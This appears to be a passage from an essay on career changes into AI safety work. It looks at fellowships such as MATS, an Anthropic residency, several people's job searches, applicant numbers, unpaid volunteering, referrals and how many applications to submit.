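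The author thought this repetition looked inefficient. A commenter disagreed, because a fellowship is a few months of funding and mentorship and some people need twice as much. Extensions serve the same purpose without a new fellowship application, and they are much easier to get than a first admission. MATS offers another six or twelve months and has recently accepted about 80 per cent of the fellows who applied for them, while Pivotal extended about 90 per cent in its last cohort.

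In a 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, but the written summary plays them down and puts connections and CVs first. That order can be defended if all the answers about reputation and contacts are added together. The respondents chose to take part, and the analyst warned that successful alumni were over-represented. In an earlier survey, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 63 per cent had met a research collaborator through the programme, as Bailey met Bloom.

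### A residency for senior engineers

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic took applications for a residency aimed at people poorly served by most fellowships: professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a grade above senior engineer at many companies). Applicants needed no background in machine learning, and the programme includes a mentor and time for self-study. Placements last six weeks to six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, at least four times the MATS stipend.

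Anthropic reasoned that knowing which research is worth doing matters more as AI models improve, and that senior people from other fields often have that judgement already. The residency round closed on 22 November, and Anthropic has published no acceptance rate. The residency is open to far fewer career-changers than MATS is, and Bailey would almost certainly have been too junior for it when he applied for his grant.

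## Job applications, referrals and the first offer

Most fellowships train researchers, so they are little help to someone who wants to run an organisation's budget, events or website. Chapman, Philippon and Marais all ended up looking for that kind of work. Chapman and Philippon found it, and Marais was still looking when she wrote.

### Chapman's 51 applications

Before this search, Chapman had last applied for a job in 1994. He could take his time because he was close to retirement, his consulting work had slowed down and his family supported him.

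One career-changer spent 17 per cent of the 740 hours he logged by the end of 2024 on podcasts (roughly 125 hours), 11 per cent on job applications (about 80 hours) and 9 per cent on 136 one-to-one conversations, most of which lasted half an hour or less. He assumed at first that little of his old career would carry over to such a different subject. He realised only around April 2024 that he could offer his management experience. He applied for 19 senior posts with titles such as chief of staff and head of operations.

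He gives two totals for his 2024 applications, 21 and 24, and 24 fits the rest of his record better. He applied for 27 more jobs in the first four months of 2025, which brings the total to 51, and he reports 50 rejections before he became operations director at MATS that June. In those four months he also had eight interviews with five organisations and did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510.

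The Centre for Effective Altruism rejected his application to be its head of operations, but its staff remembered him and paid him to draw up its first operations budget. When the job search dragged on, he reluctantly joined Catalyze Impact's incubator, which helps people start AI safety organisations. There he met researchers from Cadenza Labs and became their unpaid, part-time chief operating officer for six months. One of them persuaded him to stay in the San Francisco Bay Area for a week after a conference, and they worked in two shared offices that turned out to be where MATS operates.

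Three of the references he gave MATS came from this period, one from the budget contract and two from the incubator. Only one other reference vouched for the skills he had built up in urban planning. Those were the skills he was offering employers, and he noticed that they had hardly changed in two years. The search seems to have given employers more ways to check his abilities without improving them much. He didn't think every step had been necessary, but readers can't tell from his log which ones were.

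### Philippon's three months

Philippon expected to need a few years to qualify for a job in AI safety. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations*, she writes that she had a job in the field three months after leaving her engineering job in 2023.

Nicolas Miailhe, an AI policy expert, needed someone to run a seminar on AI for policymakers from Pacific countries. Philippon had ignored the advertisement because it was for an internship and asked for event-planning experience, and she was no longer a student. But she had been volunteering at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, where she ran events, proofread documents and looked for tasks that everyone else was neglecting. CeSIA's executive director, a friend, knew she was free and asked her personally whether she was interested.

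She ranks that referral first among the causes, and Miailhe told her it was the main reason he accepted her. She ranks her two years in the French EA and AI safety communities second. The third cause is a rare fit, since Miailhe urgently needed a French speaker who knew about AI safety, and she may have been the only candidate. She ranks money last. Her savings and unemployment benefits let her accept a low salary before she knew whether she would also get a grant.

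The three months began when she left her old job. By then she had already read widely, been to several EA conferences and volunteered at CeSIA, and she shared a house with two people who worked in AI safety. For someone starting with none of that, two years is a better estimate. Her first two causes are also hard to separate, because without those two years she would have had nobody to refer her.

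Philippon concluded that getting into AI policy without experience is "somewhat easy" for people who show initiative and accept some trade-offs. One trade-off she made was working for nine months with little supervision on the hardest job she had ever done. The event went well, but she wishes she had made a fixed amount of weekly mentoring a condition of taking the job.

### Marais's six months

Marais also started by volunteering, but without Philippon's two years of contacts. She researched what users needed and redesigned the events page for AISafety.com, a site that lists resources for newcomers. She also redesigned IAIGA.org and set up a database of signatures for it. Two career-advice services and people at a London conference told her that the field needed her skills, although she rarely saw those skills listed on job boards. By June 2026 she had spent six months treating her paid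 work "like a side project". She had some promising leads but no paid work in the field.

Six months of searching is too short to count as a failure. Cameron, a former product manager interviewed by 80,000 Hours, needed 17 months and about 20 applications to become a research manager at MATS. Cameron had a new baby, would not leave London and ruled out temporary work. Renn, a communications specialist from the United Nations, took five or six months and applied only to organisations she was excited about. Like Philippon, she had overlooked the job she eventually got. Her 80,000 Hours adviser introduced her to the chief of staff at SaferAI, who encouraged her to apply.

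### How many people apply

Employers rarely publish how many people apply for each job. Three of Chapman's rejection emails from 2024 included the number of applicants: 372 for an operations manager job, 170 for an operations lead and 130 for a chief of staff. In 2026 an unnamed organisation told interviewers it had received 670 applications for one special-projects position.

No AI laboratory appears to have published the number of applicants for a safety job in 2025 or 2026. No software engineer seems to have written a detailed account of applying directly to a laboratory for a job, either. The closest is a blog post, *I failed my Anthropic interview* (Fail. Learn. Repeat., 2025), by an anonymous applicant for a research fellowship. Anthropic asked for references and set a 90-minute coding test, and the applicant didn't get in.

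Large applicant numbers make the competition look worse than it is for a good applicant. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the previous three years' writing about hiring, reports anecdotes of generalist openings that drew hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom met the employer's expectations. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. If 20 such people competed for one job, each would have about a 5 per cent chance.

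An early rejection may be a poor measure of the applicant. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, a 2023 post by the founder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, originally told applicants rejected before an interview that they clearly weren't ready. Neel Nanda, who selects fellows for MATS, objected that screening CVs is very noisy. He learns far more from the ten-hour task he sets applicants, and accepts many whose CVs look mediocre. The founder changed the sentence to "You might not be there yet".

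### Writing in public or showing the work

Like Marais, the hiring manager Ben West had doubts about public writing and preferred to see the work itself, but he made an exception for jobs that leave little work to show. He thought an essay about recruiting might be one of the better ways for a recruiter to demonstrate skill, even though recruiters don't usually write much.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which summarises replies from 38 people running AI safety organisations, makes a stronger case for publishing. The respondents strongly urged job-hunters to share their work and their career change publicly, because employers need to know that someone is capable, energetic and reasonable. They counted projects, videos and useful tools as well as essays. By that standard, Marais's redesigned events page is already a publication, which removes much of the disagreement with West.

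The Apollo founder imagines two candidates for a research job who have similar training and equally interesting ideas. One has also spent three months on a project, published the code and written a report. An employer can judge that person's ability much better, and can see that they finish things and probably enjoy the work. The founder's own blog posts had a more direct benefit, since almost everyone who got in touch about a job or project mentioned one of them.

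A commenter on Marais's post argued that a hiring process built on such signals favours communications specialists and filters out good engineers and project managers. The experience of another commenter, Cathy Bogaart, doesn't fit that theory well. She had worked in communications for more than 20 years and followed a similar path to Marais, but still had not found the right job. She considered public writing necessary but not sufficient.

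### Unpaid work and savings

Philippon's referral is the clearest example of volunteering leading to a job. In another, the person whose group ran AISafety.com later handed the whole organisation to Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* tells this story and argues that organisations spend a lot on recruitment and would often be happy to skip it for someone whose work they have already seen. The post calls this an assumption, and there are no figures on how many volunteers get hired.

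Karen Alston, who was making a similar career change to Marais, asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford long uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her mentors was leaving because they had family obligations and needed an income. Marais had heard "whispers of exploitation" and worried about what happens when people need to work for free to get hired and are also expected to make sacrifices for the cause. A third commenter doubted that generalists were in short supply, since employers desperate for them would hardly need them to work unpaid for months.

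Marais partly defended the system in reply to Alston. She thought it might be somewhat appropriate for a field that depends on a small pool of donors to select people who can live with uncertainty. That is a reason to want staff who can cope if a grant ends, but a weaker reason to test them before they have been paid anything, because some may cope well thanks to their savings rather than their temperament.

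Employers can learn about people from their unpaid work, but relying on it can exclude good people who can't work for free. Employers can learn much of the same from paid work. Chapman's work tests in 2025 paid about $56 an hour on average, and his budget contract gave him a reference as well as a fee. Mark Aiken, another commenter, suggested that organisations offer outsiders more short contracts, for example to write a communications strategy or review legal templates. Both sides would learn whether they suited each other, and the organisation would get a finished piece of work either way. Marais liked the idea and wanted to ask hiring managers what was stopping them from using freelancers.

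Until such contracts are common, savings largely determine who can search full-time. One commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommended having enough money to last at least six months longer than planned, and preferably a year longer. Others advised anyone with dependants to put earning first. One had seen people made to feel uncommitted for not leaving their jobs or degrees, when leaving would have put their families in financial trouble. Several suggested keeping a paid job and finding four to eight hours a week for AI safety projects, which is slower but doesn't depend on savings.

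### Context or connections

Employers often explain rejections by saying applicants lack context. A field-builder who had talked to dozens of professionals at conferences gave the example of a highly skilled newcomer who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. The newcomer was rejected in the first round and couldn't understand why, but said "Oh, I get it now" after attending an EA conference.

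One of Marais's commenters distinguished context (knowledge that helps someone do a particular job) from alignment (belief in the organisation's mission). The commenter, for example, understood their own employer's product well but didn't think much of it, and would leave for a better offer. A hiring manager at a small AI governance group cared much more about alignment. Applicants needed to have thought seriously about the risks, but didn't have to know the field's jargon or its famous people.

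Knowledge may be fairly quick to acquire. Several respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could provide enough context for jobs outside technical research, at least for people who were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. Chapman had far more experience than that and had finished three courses by the end of 2024, but he still had most of his applications to make. Either the employers he applied to wanted more context than those respondents thought necessary, or something else was holding him back.

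Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, suggested that employers can be picky. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, had replied that applicants with great credentials often lack context or a particular skill, and that organisations struggle to manage more staff. Nick answered that any employer with 300 good applicants will choose the one who needs the least training. He argued that if the work were truly urgent, organisations would hire and train people quickly, as technology companies did during the pandemic. He added that if managers were the bottleneck, funders should pay for more management.

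Both explanations can be true of the same vacancy. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* summarises interviews with hiring managers, whose main difficulty was finding people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently. An organisation with few managers has good reason to want such people, and if it receives many applications, it can wait for them. Nick's comparison with technology companies applies less well to small organisations because, as another commenter pointed out, a company with tens of thousands of staff can take more risks on each hire.

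Referrals are an easy way to find people who need little supervision. West said that advertising for a "highly skilled generalist" mostly tests applicants' self-confidence, whereas people he trusts can judge who fits that description as he would. He admitted that relying on referrals meant not hiring from outside his circle. Aiken called the result "musical chairs", with the same people moving between the same organisations.

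Nobody seems to have measured how many paid roles bypass open competition. The field-builder guessed 30 to 50 per cent, and a commenter guessed more than 80 per cent for senior roles and about 20 per cent for junior ones. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that when it searched for candidates on employers' behalf, about half of the people eventually hired had never been in its database. The figure doesn't show whether the employers already knew those people.

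The same conferences and projects gave Chapman both context and connections, so his search doesn't show which mattered more. Goodfire's head of finance, who was hired after applying through its website form, is a somewhat clearer case. He had read about AI risk for years and taken a BlueDot course, but did little networking during his search. That can evidently be enough for someone with a scarce skill who applies to a young company. For most generalists, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes personal connections as the most promising way in.

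### Many applications, a few or none

*Don't think, just apply! (usually)* recommends deciding quickly whether to apply for each opening, applying if the answer is probably yes, and saving careful thought for long work tests and offers. It also suggests that 50 applications is probably too many, but Chapman needed almost exactly that number.

A commenter on an EA Forum essay about rejection suggested a way to decide whether to apply for a job. Suppose an applicant has a 1 per cent chance of an offer, thinks the offer would be worth $20,000 to them and values their time at $20 an hour. The application is then worth $200, or ten hours of work. That is enough to justify a one-hour form, but not a 40-hour process if the applicant had to commit to all of it at the start. Applicants can decide again after each round, though, and by the time they reach a long work test their chances are much better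 than 1 per cent.

The Apollo founder applied to only five or six organisations in 2022, after choosing independent research as a fallback and ruling out any employer that seemed worse. Each application had an estimated 5 to 20 per cent chance of success, which gave about a 50 per cent chance of at least one offer. Several applications reached the final stage, but none succeeded. Preparing for that outcome had made it less frightening, and the plan had taken at most 20 hours to draw up.

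*Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes about seven months of 2025 spent concentrating on applications. The writer became discouraged and concluded that applicants were practising how to look competent when they could be doing something useful. The post recommends choosing a risk, finding the people already working on it and offering them specific help. This advice is for people who expect very powerful AI soon, can motivate themselves and have a financial safety net. The post gives no count of the writer's applications and doesn't mention a job that came from the new approach.

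One reader warned that policy work is hard to start without contacts and credentials, and that beginners can do real harm. The author answered that people can help in small ways, such as offering to fix mistakes they spot on an organisation's website. Another reader, who could only do projects part-time, still thought it made sense to apply for suitable jobs, because getting one would let them work 40 hours a week instead of a few. They suggested spending 80 per cent of the time on projects and 20 per cent on applications, but admitted the numbers were arbitrary.

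Chapman and Philippon both kept applying while they volunteered. When MATS asked Chapman for references, he could name recent colleagues.
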